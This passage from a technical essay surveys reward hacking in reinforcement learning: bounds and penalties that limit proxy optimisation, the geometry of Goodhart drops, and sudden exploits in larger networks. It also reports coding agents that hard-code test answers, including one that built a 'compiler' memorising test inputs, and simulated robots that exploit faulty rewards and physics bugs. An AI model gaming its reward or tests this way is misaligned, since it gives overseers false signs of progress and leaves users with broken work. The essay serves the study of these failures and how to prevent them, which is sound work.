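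The factor 1/ρ might suggest that a worse proxy gives a better guarantee. It doesn't, because no policy can raise the proxy by more than √χ² standard deviations. The best possible guarantee is therefore 0.5 · √χ² at a correlation of 0.8, but only about 0.2 · √χ² at 0.4. (Laidlaw and colleagues write that the bound decreases as the correlation rises, but their own formula shows its ceiling rising.)

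In training, the method maximises the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Designers can estimate the proxy gain and the divergence without measuring the true reward, but they need a value for ρ. The bound also assumes that the new policy does only things that the base policy sometimes does. Without this assumption, the bound would count the claw's hovering as an improvement. Under the grasping policy, the claw appears to grasp the object exactly when it really grasps it, so the correlation is 1 and the penalty vanishes.

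### Limiting where the robot goes

Developers of language models already penalise departures from a base policy, usually by measuring how far the new policy's choice of action differs from the base policy's at each state. For a chatbot that receives one prompt and gives one response, this is equivalent to comparing occupancy measures, because the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

A robot's actions affect what it meets next, so small differences between policies accumulate. Suppose a robot walks along a ledge for 200 steps, with a 0.01% chance of stepping off at each step under the base policy and a 1% chance under the new policy. The policies' action probabilities differ by less than one percentage point in every state, but the chance of a fall rises from 2% to 87%. A penalty on the occupancy measure reflects the extra time the robot spends at the bottom of the ledge. Laidlaw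 and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities, whatever its form and strength, can guarantee an improvement in general, because there is some environment in which a policy raises the penalised proxy and lowers the true reward.

They tested both kinds of penalty in five settings. The first was traffic, and the second was a pandemic simulator whose proxy omits the political consequences of lockdowns. The third was a blood glucose controller whose proxy puts the price of insulin ahead of the patient's health. The fourth was a language model trained on a small reward model, with a larger one as the true reward. The fifth was a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes and gets a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appears watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the chi-squared divergence for both penalties. Higher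 is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on actions | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
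| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | same as on actions | not trained |

Without a penalty, the trained policy performed worse than the base policy in every setting. The penalty on occupancy worked better than the penalty on actions wherever the two differ. The reason is clearest in the glucose setting, where giving slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in action but over time takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

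The choice of divergence also matters, because the more common Kullback–Leibler divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more often the new policy visits a state. It therefore only weakly penalises a policy that starts to favour rare states. In these experiments, the chi-squared version usually performed as well as the Kullback–Leibler version or better.

These results are encouraging, but Laidlaw and colleagues reported each penalty at the strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't identify that strength. This is less worrying for the occupancy penalties, which worked over a wider range of strengths. Only the traffic and tomato settings involve anything like an embodied agent, and neither has the contact forces or camera images of a real robot. The method also has to estimate the divergence with a second neural network,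 trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, so the guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Training against every plausible true reward

The penalised method still maximises one particular proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy on the base policy's behaviour, since any of these could be the true reward. They use a formula to find which of these rewards gives a policy its lowest score, then train the policy to raise that lowest score.

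This leads to a tighter bound. Writing g for the proxy gain,

true gain ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − g²)

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is looser because it allows for a policy that puts its whole shift into E, even though such a policy couldn't raise the proxy by a full standard deviation with a divergence of 1. With a divergence of 4, the new bound is about −0.24, so it still guarantees no improvement. Both bounds reach zero at the same divergence, so the new bound guarantees a larger improvement without widening the range in which some improvement is certain.

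Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on the same five settings, using a scale on which the base policy scores 0. Under the worst-case reward, their policy scored −268 in the traffic setting, while the policy from the earlier method scored −19,600. In the glucose setting, the scores were −1.7 and −28. Their policy's scores are much better than the earlier method's but still below the base policy's. The scores also exclude any behaviour the base policy never showed, for which the worst case has no limit.

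Measured by the true reward, the paper's policy did better than the earlier method in the pandemic setting, slightly better in the glucose setting, and somewhat worse in the other three. This is roughly what one would expect from a method that gives up some performance under the most likely reward to protect against the unlikely ones.

The true reward depends heavily on the assumed correlation. In the tomato setting, the base policy's true reward was 6.0. Training with assumed correlations from 0.2 to 0.6 raised it to between 6.7 and 8.2, but training with 0.1, or with 0.7 or more, lowered it to about 1 or less. Liu and colleagues suggest scoring a sample of the base policy's behaviour by the true reward, calculating a confidence interval for the correlation and training with its lower end. For a robot, people could carefully inspect and score a few hundred ordinary rollouts, which is much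 easier than writing down the true reward.

In a second version of the method, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles. The worst-case weights show which feature the policy neglects most. For the traffic policy trained against all correlated rewards, nearly all the weight fell on the gap between vehicles, so an engineer would know to check for tailgating first. This version earned the highest true reward of any method in the pandemic setting, but its advantage shrank when the worst-case reward used features missing from its training.

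### What the limit holds back

The limits behind these guarantees can also rule out better behaviours, because the divergence measures only how unusual a behaviour is. Suppose the base policy always picks up a plate by its rim. Sliding the plate to the edge of the table and lifting it from below might be faster and safer. If the base policy never does this, the divergence is infinite, just as it is for hovering in front of the camera. If the base policy does it 1% of the time, a robot that switches to it entirely has a divergence of 99. With a correlation of 0.8, the proxy would then have to rise by about six standard deviations before the bound guaranteed an improvement in true reward.

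Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can't show any improvement if the only way to improve on the base policy is to do something it never does. They also construct cases in which a policy does better on both rewards and stays within familiar behaviour, yet the bound never rises above zero. These limitations may partly explain the pandemic results, where training with the occupancy penalty achieved only 11% of the improvement from training on the true reward, compared with about 85% in the traffic and glucose settings.

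The loss in performance is smallest when the base policy is already close to optimal, because a policy that satisfies the bound is then close to optimal too. A robot that has learned from skilled demonstrations can therefore learn to do what its demonstrators did more consistently, but it gets little help in discovering techniques that none of them tried. Designers can add demonstrations of a new technique to make it part of the base policy's behaviour, but they then have to check that the proxy still tracks the true reward for that technique.

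Stopping training early is a cruder limit, because it caps training time without measuring how far the policy has diverged from the base policy. All of these limits also depend on where the designers measure behaviour. If they estimate the divergence inside a world model, the guarantee covers only the model's predictions, and a policy can stay close to the base policy there while behaving quite differently in a real kitchen.

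## How optimisation moves a policy into the gap

To stop training at the right time, designers would need to know how the true return changes as the proxy return rises, but they can usually see only the proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why the true return often rises first and falls later. It uses the picture from the previous section, in which each policy's occupancy measure is a point in a solid region and each reward is a direction.

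### The shape of the region

If the agent has finitely many states and actions, the region is a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, with flat faces and sharp corners. Each corner is a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state. Every other policy's occupancy measure is a weighted average of corners. With 10 states and 3 actions there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 deterministic policies, in a space of 10 × (3 − 1) = 20 dimensions. (Each state contributes two dimensions because the third action's probability follows from the other two.)

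A policy reaches a face when it stops taking some action in some state altogether. The occupancy measure's weight on that state-action pair is then zero and can't go lower.

Karwowski and colleagues model training as steepest ascent, which moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance. Inside the polytope, the path is a straight line in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true return also rises along this line.

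When the policy reaches a face, it can't continue in a straight line. It keeps only the part of its motion that runs along the face, so the path bends. The new direction still raises the proxy return but may lower the true return. The policy then moves along the face until it meets another one, where the path bends again and the same risk arises.

The risk that optimising the proxy lowers the true return tends to grow as training goes on. Let φ be the angle between the path and the proxy's direction, and θ the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The true return can fall only if φ + θ exceeds 90°. The angle φ is zero on the first straight stretch and never shrinks at a bend. If φ were smaller on a later stretch than on an earlier one, a straight cut across the polytope would also have had a smaller φ than the earlier stretch, and steepest ascent would have taken it. So the path turns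 further from the proxy's direction as the easy gains in proxy return run out, and a smaller disagreement between the two rewards can then lower the true return.

### A robot that sweeps dirt under the rug

A cleaning robot with two decisions can show the bend. Let x be the share of the open floor that it sweeps, and y the share of the dirt beside a rug that it pushes underneath. Both run from 0 to 1, so the polytope is a square. The proxy is the amount of dirt no longer in the camera's view, 2x + y. The true reward is 2x − y, because someone will later have to lift the rug and clean under it.

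The robot starts at (0, 0), doing nothing. The proxy rises fastest if x grows twice as fast as y, so the robot moves along that line until it reaches (1, 0.5). It has then swept the whole floor, so x can't increase further. The robot can now raise the proxy only by pushing more dirt under the rug, so it moves along the edge of the square to (1, 1).

The table shows the robot's progress along this path. The last column gives the true reward in a different room, where a dustpan lies in place of the rug and the true reward is 2x + 0.5y.

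| x | y | Proxy | True reward with rug | True reward with dustpan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2.5 |

With the rug, the true reward peaks at 1.5 and then drops to 1, while the proxy climbs to 3. The proxy's gain per unit of distance falls from about 2.24 to 1 at the bend. An engineer who plots only the proxy sees the same curve in the room with the dustpan, where the rest of the training is useful, and in both rooms it looks like ordinary diminishing returns.

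A more accurate proxy can raise the peak true reward without changing where training ends. Suppose the designers cut the weight on y from 1 to 0.2. The robot now finishes the floor at (1, 0.1), with a true reward of 1.9. If training continues, it still moves to (1, 1), because hiding dirt still increases the proxy reward slightly and nothing else increases it at all. To change the end point, the designers would have to reduce the weight on hidden dirt to zero or below.

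### How often the true return drops

To find out how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small decision problems. Some were grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, some had a cliff the agent could slip off, some were trees of choices, and some had random connections between up to 512 states. For each problem, they drew two rewards at random and treated one as the true reward. They then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies at varying distances from the true reward.

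They calculated the policy that balances the proxy return against a preference for acting randomly, without training neural networks. They then increased the optimisation pressure by weakening that preference step by step. A second method of adding randomness gave similar results. Of the 30,400 data points, 19.3% showed a Goodhart drop, meaning that the true return fell below its earlier peak as the pressure increased.

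Karwowski and colleagues call the phenomenon common, and it appeared in problems that nobody had built to produce it. If a developer trained robots on ten unrelated tasks, each with a one-in-five chance of a drop, at least one drop would be very likely. Still, about four in five proxies caused no drop, even under strong optimisation pressure. The 19.3% also includes drops of every size, and their sizes followed a roughly exponential distribution, so small drops were far more common than large ones.

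I would not carry the number over to real robots in either direction, since it depends on how the rewards were drawn.

Designers choose their rewards deliberately, so their proxies are probably closer to the true reward than random ones, but designers also leave things out in systematic ways. The 19.3% also excludes failures in which a policy levels off at a mediocre true return, because that return never drops.

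In further runs, Karwowski and colleagues found larger drops when the angle between proxy and true reward was larger, as the geometry predicts. Agents that gave more weight to later rewards had slightly larger drops. The number of states made no detectable difference, so these runs give no evidence that the problem fades as tasks get bigger.

### When to stop

The same geometry yields a stopping rule. Suppose the designers don't know the true reward but are confident that it lies within an angle θ of the proxy. At each step of training, they divide the gain in proxy return by the distance the policy moved in the space of occupancy measures. They stop as soon as

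proxy gain / distance moved < sin θ · (length of the proxy's direction)

The left side equals the proxy's length times cos φ, so the condition says that cos φ is less than sin θ, or that φ + θ is more than 90°. That is the point at which some reward within the allowed angle would start to fall. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round, but its formal statement is correct.)

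For the sweeping robot, the proxy's length is √5, or about 2.24, and the true angle is about 53°, so the threshold is about 1.79. The robot gains 2.24 per unit of distance on the way to (1, 0.5) and 1 along the edge, which is below the threshold, so it stops at (1, 0.5), the point with the highest true reward on its path. If the designers had believed that the angle was at most 20°, the threshold would have been about 0.76, and the robot would have continued to (1, 1).

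In the experiments the rule prevented every drop, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type of problem. The loss was smallest in the problems with random connections, where half the runs lost almost nothing, and largest in those with a cliff. In some runs stopping early increased the true reward, because it avoided a large drop. The rule loses reward because it stops when any permitted reward would fall, even if most of them would keep rising. In the room with the dustpan, designers who allowed for an angle of 53° would stop at 2.25 and miss the last 0.25, a loss of 10%.

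The rule also requires two quantities that are hard to get for a robot. One is the occupancy measure, which designers can estimate from rollouts, but the estimate is noisy and takes many runs. The other is an upper limit on θ, perhaps from experts who score a sample of behaviour. Training stops sooner than necessary if this limit is too high, but the result can be as bad as with no rule if it is too low.

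Karwowski and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the loss from stopping early. When the rule calls for a stop, designers could ask people for more information about the true reward, correct the proxy, lower the angle θ and resume optimisation. They prove that this reaches the best policy for the true reward, provided the corrections bring θ down to zero. Designers would need people's input only when the remaining uncertainty matters.

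In response to the blog post introducing the paper *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. He argued that a proxy that is nearly right everywhere leads to a nearly optimal policy, so the serious failures come from proxies that stop tracking the goal at all in some situations. His example is a bounty on dead snakes, which worked until people began to farm snakes.

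One of the researchers replied that the angle gives equal weight to all states and actions, including ones that ordinary behaviour never reaches, so two rewards can look close in practice and still be far apart by this measure. This answers the objection mathematically but makes the rule harder to use. Designers who judged the hovering claw's reward by watching ordinary grasps would have greatly underestimated θ. Limits based on occupancy divergence avoid this particular problem because they require only a correlation that designers can measure on the base policy's behaviour.

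Another reader expected the rule to stop training too early to be useful. In a video game where the proxy rewards moving right, early training also makes the character more likely to fall into the first pit, so a reward for falling into pits would rise at first too. A rule that had to keep that reward from falling would stop training before the character learned to jump. The reply was that a limit on the angle excludes rewards so opposed to the proxy. The objection still partly holds when the limit is loose, as the 44% average loss in the cliff problems suggests.

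### Larger networks and sudden changes

Steepest ascent assumes that the policy can move anywhere in the polytope. A real policy is a network of limited size with limited sensors and motors, so it can reach only part of the polytope. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when that part grows. They trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulators and varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

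Some of the proxies gave the right concerns the wrong weights. Others replaced a concern with a different measure, or applied the right measure in too small an area.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell in larger networks | Phase transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
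| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Glucose | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |
| Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Atari game | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |

The true reward fell in five cases. In four of them, the fall came with a phase transition, a sudden change in behaviour once the network passed a certain size.

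The clearest case is the highway merge that Laidlaw and colleagues later reused as their traffic setting. The reward is average speed, a proxy for short commutes. The policy controls the acceleration of cars that join the main road from a ramp. It observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars just in front and behind. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the traffic on the main road a little. Only larger networks learned to block the ramp by stopping the car there.

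Some invented numbers show why stopping on the ramp can earn more reward than merging. Suppose 20 cars travel at 30 metres per second on the main road, and a car merging from the ramp would slow everyone, itself included, to 28. If it stops instead, the average speed is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, so a reward for average speed favours stopping. A reward for short average journey times favours merging. Over a one-kilometre stretch, merging gives everyone a journey of about 36 seconds, but if the car has been waiting for ten minutes, the average is already about 60 seconds and still growing. With only 10 cars on the main road, stopping would bring the average speed down to 27.3, and merging would be the better policy under both rewards.

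The geometry may explain why such a change can be abrupt. A car that hesitates on the ramp gets the benefit of neither merging nor staying out of the way, so no series of small improvements leads from one policy to the other. Karwowski and colleagues found a similar abrupt change in a two-state example when they changed the proxy instead of the network. As the proxy moved away from the true reward, the best policy stayed at one corner and then jumped to another. Pan and colleagues didn't test this explanation for their results.

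Other forms of capability mattered besides network size. In the traffic simulator, finer control over acceleration left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. In the epidemic simulator, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, and the true reward fell slightly. In the Atari game, longer training on the proxy that undervalues smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though larger networks had not lowered it.

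The proxies were not obviously bad. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 rollouts, both early in training and at the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower after training but mostly positive, even when the policy hacked the reward. Only the merge case had a negative correlation.

Two other cases are less clear-cut. In the Atari game, larger networks scored more points despite a penalty for shooting, because they steered better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it stayed safe without shooting. In the glucose case, whether the policy failed depends on which goal counts as the true one. Pan and colleagues took the view of a patient who can't afford much insulin, so they counted a policy that lowered health risk at a higher price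 as worse. Laidlaw and colleagues' later version treats the patient's health as the true goal and price as the faulty proxy.

The researchers put the faults in these simulators on purpose, so five failures in nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The sudden changes are the more important finding, because a developer who tests a series of small networks and extrapolates would expect the next one to merge too. Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. In the merge case, detectors based on the average difference in actions ranked a bad policy above an acceptable one only 53% to 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A detector based on the range of differences did so 71% of the time, but it did poorly on another traffic task.

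### Do more capable agents hack more?

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew. Later evidence is mixed, and nearly all of it comes from language models, mostly on coding tasks.

Some evidence suggests that more capable models hack their rewards more often. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, by the end of training in one coding environment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked its reward in 8% of cases, while models with 7 to 8 billion did so in 45% to 50%. Rogero cites a test by the evaluation organisation METR in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had run on the same setup. Rogero also concludes that hacks have become more sophisticated, even though results on their frequency conflict.

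Other studies found the opposite. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined them. Every model scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but stronger models' scores dropped less on the hidden ones. Even the strongest model scored lower on the hidden tests, and letting the agents search for longer didn't reliably close the gap. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers models of 2 to 32 billion parameters, larger models also hacked less, but the largest still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with an improved reward.

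The gap between visible and hidden test scores in *SpecBench* doesn't distinguish cheating from poor work. One agent cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that memorised the test inputs. But a weak model that writes features that don't fit together, without cheating, also passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. Stronger models may therefore do better partly because they are better programmers.

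Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, looked for hacks more directly, using model judges and human review. They found no significant trend over time across all models, though the hacking rate fell with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models. They warn that a fixed set of problems can't establish whether models hack less as they improve, because the hacking may move to harder tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives some support to that warning, since hacking increased with task difficulty for most of the models tested.

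One reason is that an agent hacks more when solving problems properly earns too little reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that hacked, went back to solving problems properly, and then returned to hacking. On easier problems, one small model kept solving them properly, while another, which solved fewer of them, relapsed. Both models relapsed sooner when there was a limit on how many correct solutions counted towards training.

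The amount of reinforcement learning also affects how much a model hacks. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related DeepSeek models on the same tasks and found much more hacking in the one that had reinforcement learning after its initial training. *SimHack* (2026) found that even a policy that rarely hacks before training can still learn an exploit quickly.

These results conflict less if one separates an agent's ability to do the job from its ability to carry out the exploit. Suppose the sweeping robot can cover only 30% of the floor but can easily push dirt under the rug. Full training takes it to (0.3, 1), where the true reward is −0.4. Perfect sweeping would raise the true reward to 1. Now suppose instead that the robot sweeps perfectly but can lift the rug only far enough to hide 20% of the dirt beside it. Full training takes it to (1, 0.2), where the true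 reward is 1.8. A gripper that let it hide all of that dirt would lower the true reward to 1.

Hard-coding the answers to a test is often easier than writing a working program, so weaker coding models may be more likely to do it. In the merge case, small networks could do the intended task, and only larger ones found the exploit. The hovering claw is more like the coding case, because holding a claw in front of a camera takes less skill than grasping a ball.

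## Faults in hand-written rewards for physical tasks

A hand-written reward is a formula that an engineer can read, unlike the human ratings behind the hovering claw. The same mistakes recur in these formulas, and the exploit often follows from simple arithmetic.

Many of the mistakes come from shaping, or adding rewards for intermediate progress. Designers use shaping because an agent may not learn a task if only success is rewarded. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The arm didn't learn the task when only stacked bricks earned a reward, because random movements almost never stack anything. It succeeded once it also earned rewards for reaching the brick, grasping it and carrying it towards the other one. But Popov and colleagues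 warn that shaping typically changes which policy is best, and that in a complex task a small mistake can make learning fail completely.

### Rewards collected in a loop

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the classic case, in which an agent was trained to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for moving towards the goal but did not penalize it for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

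Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and every metre of progress earns a point, with no penalty for moving away. Riding straight there earns 1,000 points and ends the ride. If the bicycle instead rides in a circle 20 metres across, it gets about 20 metres closer on one half of each lap and moves 20 metres back on the other, so each lap earns about 20 points. After 50 laps it has earned about as much as the straight ride, and it can keep going. Unless arriving earns a large bonus, the best plan is to ride almost to the goal and circle there. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a similar failure in a boat-racing game, where the agent circled instead of finishing the race.

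Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general repair. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which gives every state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. A step from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this removes loops, add up the discounted extra rewards over a rollout:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] + …

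The first term in each bracket cancels the second term in the next, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T steps. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as the rollout continues, and the total becomes −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gets the same extra return, so the ranking of policies can't change. In the geometric picture of the previous section, the extra reward is at right angles to the polytope, so moving within the polytope can't increase the extra return.

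Without discounting, the circling bicycle now loses on one half of each lap exactly what it gains on the other. With discounting, the bicycle can earn points by standing still, but no more in total than by riding to the goal. If γ is 0.99 and it stands still 100 metres from the goal, it earns −99 + 100 = 1 point per step. Over an endless rollout, the discounted points add up to 100, and riding to the goal also earns exactly 100. The choice between the two therefore depends only on the original reward. If a rollout can end early, for instance in a fall, the total also depends on where it ended, so the designer has to set the potential of every end state to zero.

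Ng and colleagues also prove that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. To use such a change safely, a designer has to know something more about the environment.

The extra reward in potential-based shaping never changes the ranking, but it helps by giving the learner a better first guess. Wiewiora (2011) explains this for learners that store an estimate of the return for each action in each state. For these learners, shaping leads to the same updates as starting the estimates at values taken from the potential.

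The guarantee covers only the added reward. If the original reward has a fault, the shaped version has the same fault and may lead the policy to exploit it sooner. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping terms, which lack the guarantee, and tests of potential-based shaping have mostly used grid worlds or simple systems. Engineers may prefer the simpler terms partly because many terms in a robot's reward are supposed to change the best policy. A penalty on motor torque, for example, would be pointless if it left the ranking of policies unchanged.

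A robot can also get stuck on an intermediate reward without moving in a loop, like the earlier robot that held a block over a shelf. In some of Popov and colleagues' trials, the arm grasped the brick but never stacked it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. At each time step, the reward was 0.25 for a grasp and 1 for stacked bricks. Suppose 60 steps remain, placing the brick takes 5 steps without reward, and a failed attempt earns nothing more. Holding the brick earns 15 points and a successful attempt earns 55, so trying to stack earns more on average only if it succeeds more than about 27% of the time. A policy that is still learning to place bricks won't succeed that often, so it earns more by holding the brick.

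Popov and colleagues also found that they could avoid shaping by starting training rollouts at points along successful runs, some with the brick almost in place. A reward given only for stacked bricks was then enough. The method needs a human demonstrator or an earlier policy to supply those runs, but it adds nothing to the reward that a policy could exploit.

### Measuring the wrong point

The same arm sometimes flipped the brick over instead of lifting it. Popov and colleagues report only that the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues later wrote that the reward measured the height of the brick's bottom face.

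The published reward counts a grasp once the brick's underside is at least 3 centimetres above the table. This rule assumes that the underside can only get that high if the arm is holding the brick. But if the brick is 3 centimetres thick, turning it upside down raises the original underside by 3 centimetres while the brick still rests on the table. The reward can be fixed by measuring the height of whichever part of the brick is lowest at that moment.

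*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a very similar mistake. The paper collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve designs in a computer, using programs that repeatedly keep the highest-scoring candidates and vary them. Both this method and reinforcement learning search for a higher score, though evolution often changes the body as well as the behaviour.

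One of these researchers, Krcah, wanted simulated creatures that jump. Krcah first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that didn't move. Krcah then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which kicked off and toppled head first so that the foot of the pole swung up. Their scores were nearly ten times higher, and Krcah found out why only by watching them. Measuring the lowest block at each moment, rather than the one that started lowest, would have excluded both the towers and the toppling creatures.

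A reward can also take its measurement at the wrong time. In 1994 Karl Sims scored simulated creatures on their average ground speed over ten seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. The search instead produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, some with a somersault that carried them further. Sims fixed the score by letting each creature settle before the measurement began, so that falling from its starting height no longer counted.

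### Simulator bugs

In the next few cases, a sensible score failed because the simulated physics was wrong. When Sims tried to breed swimmers, some reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts very fast. The simulator used Euler's method, which assumes speeds and forces stay constant within each time step.

A part on a spring shows why fast twitching gains energy. The basic version of Euler's method multiplies the part's energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, where h is the time step and ω measures how fast the part oscillates. Over 100 steps, this adds about 1% to the energy of a slow movement with ωh = 0.01, but multiplies the energy of a twitch ten times faster by 2.7. An engineer who checked the simulator on ordinary movements would hardly notice the error.

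Simulated collisions caused similar problems. Sims's jumping creatures evolved to knock two of their own corners together in a way that threw them into the air. In a later soft-robot project by Cheney and colleagues, the simulator saved computation by taking longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, which sank into the ground during the long steps. As in the contact bug described earlier, the simulator pushed them out, and the repeated pushes made them drift quickly across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum body size, added damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

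Feldt's work on aircraft carriers produced a more worrying exploit, because it would have been lethal. The task was to control the brakes on a cable that stops a landing aircraft, with a better score for lower forces on the aircraft and pilot. Feldt expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They used forces so large that the number overflowed the computer's storage and rolled over to zero, which earned a perfect score. (A 16-bit counter, for example, holds numbers up to 65,535, and adding one more gives 0.)

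These bugs are usually easy to fix once found, but another may turn up. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms in which the program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed their model to forbid this, but gave up the collaboration when the next search found a different violation of physics.

Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 stories from 90 submissions for being surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often simulators fail. The stories are also old, and simulators have improved since. But the problem persists, and the Euler example suggests this is because developers test a simulator on movements that people expect, while optimisation searches well outside that range.

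### Faults visible in the formula

In a more recent study, *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) trained a simulated humanoid 1.91 metres tall to stand, walk and follow reference movements, in four stages on one laptop. The study has one author, one random seed and no physical robot, so its measurements show that these faults can happen but not how common they are. The algebra behind the faults applies to any reward with the same terms.

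The first fault is in a very common reward for following a speed command. A robot told to move at speed c that actually moves at speed v receives a reward of exp(−(c − v)²/σ²). This bell-shaped curve peaks at the correct speed and is flat at the top, so small errors barely reduce the reward. With σ at 0.5 metres per second, a robot told to stand still receives 0.85 out of 1 while drifting at 0.2 metres per second.

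That leaves the robot open to any steady incentive to move. Suppose stepping forward makes balancing slightly easier, which is worth a·v in extra return. Near zero the total is about 1 − v²/σ² + a·v, which is highest at

v = aσ²/2

Any positive a therefore causes some drift. If a is 0.4, the best speed is 0.05 metres per second, where the robot loses 0.01 on tracking and gains 0.02 on balance. Bora's policy crept forward whenever the command was to stand still.

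Narrowing the bell by halving σ would cut the drift to a quarter, but it would also give almost no guidance to a robot that is far from the right speed. An error of 1 metre per second earns a reward of 0.018 with the original σ and about a ten-millionth with half of it. Bora instead added a penalty of 1.5 times the speed whenever the command is zero. This penalty grows linearly from zero speed, so standing still scores higher than drifting slowly as long as a is below 1.5. Measured drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

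The second fault is leaving a joint out of the reward. For walking on rough ground, Bora removed the penalty on waist rotation because that penalty came from a configuration written for a robot that turns at the hips. With no term for the waist, its angle depended on whatever slight effect it had on the rest of the reward. If turning further always helps a little, the joint turns until something stops it. The waist ended up at its mechanical limit of 45 degrees and stayed there for every step of the test.

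Every logged statistic had improved. The twisted robot's average reward was 27.4 and it fell in 2.8% of runs, compared with 25.7 and 5.3% for the corrected policy. Anyone choosing between the two by these numbers would have picked the twisted one. A robot that can't face forwards is of little use for most jobs, even if it is arguably the better walker, and the reward didn't account for this. In the corrected version, the robot observes a target angle for its waist and earns a reward for matching it. A quadratic penalty for moving the waist away from the centre would also have kept the joint off its limit, provided the penalty was strong enough to outweigh the slight benefit of turning.

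The third fault was in a curriculum, a schedule that makes the task harder as the robot improves. The robot had to lift one leg in time with a reference movement, and the schedule raised the target height whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians, about 14 degrees. The target kept rising even though the main hip joint was off by 59 degrees and both of the robot's feet stayed on the ground.

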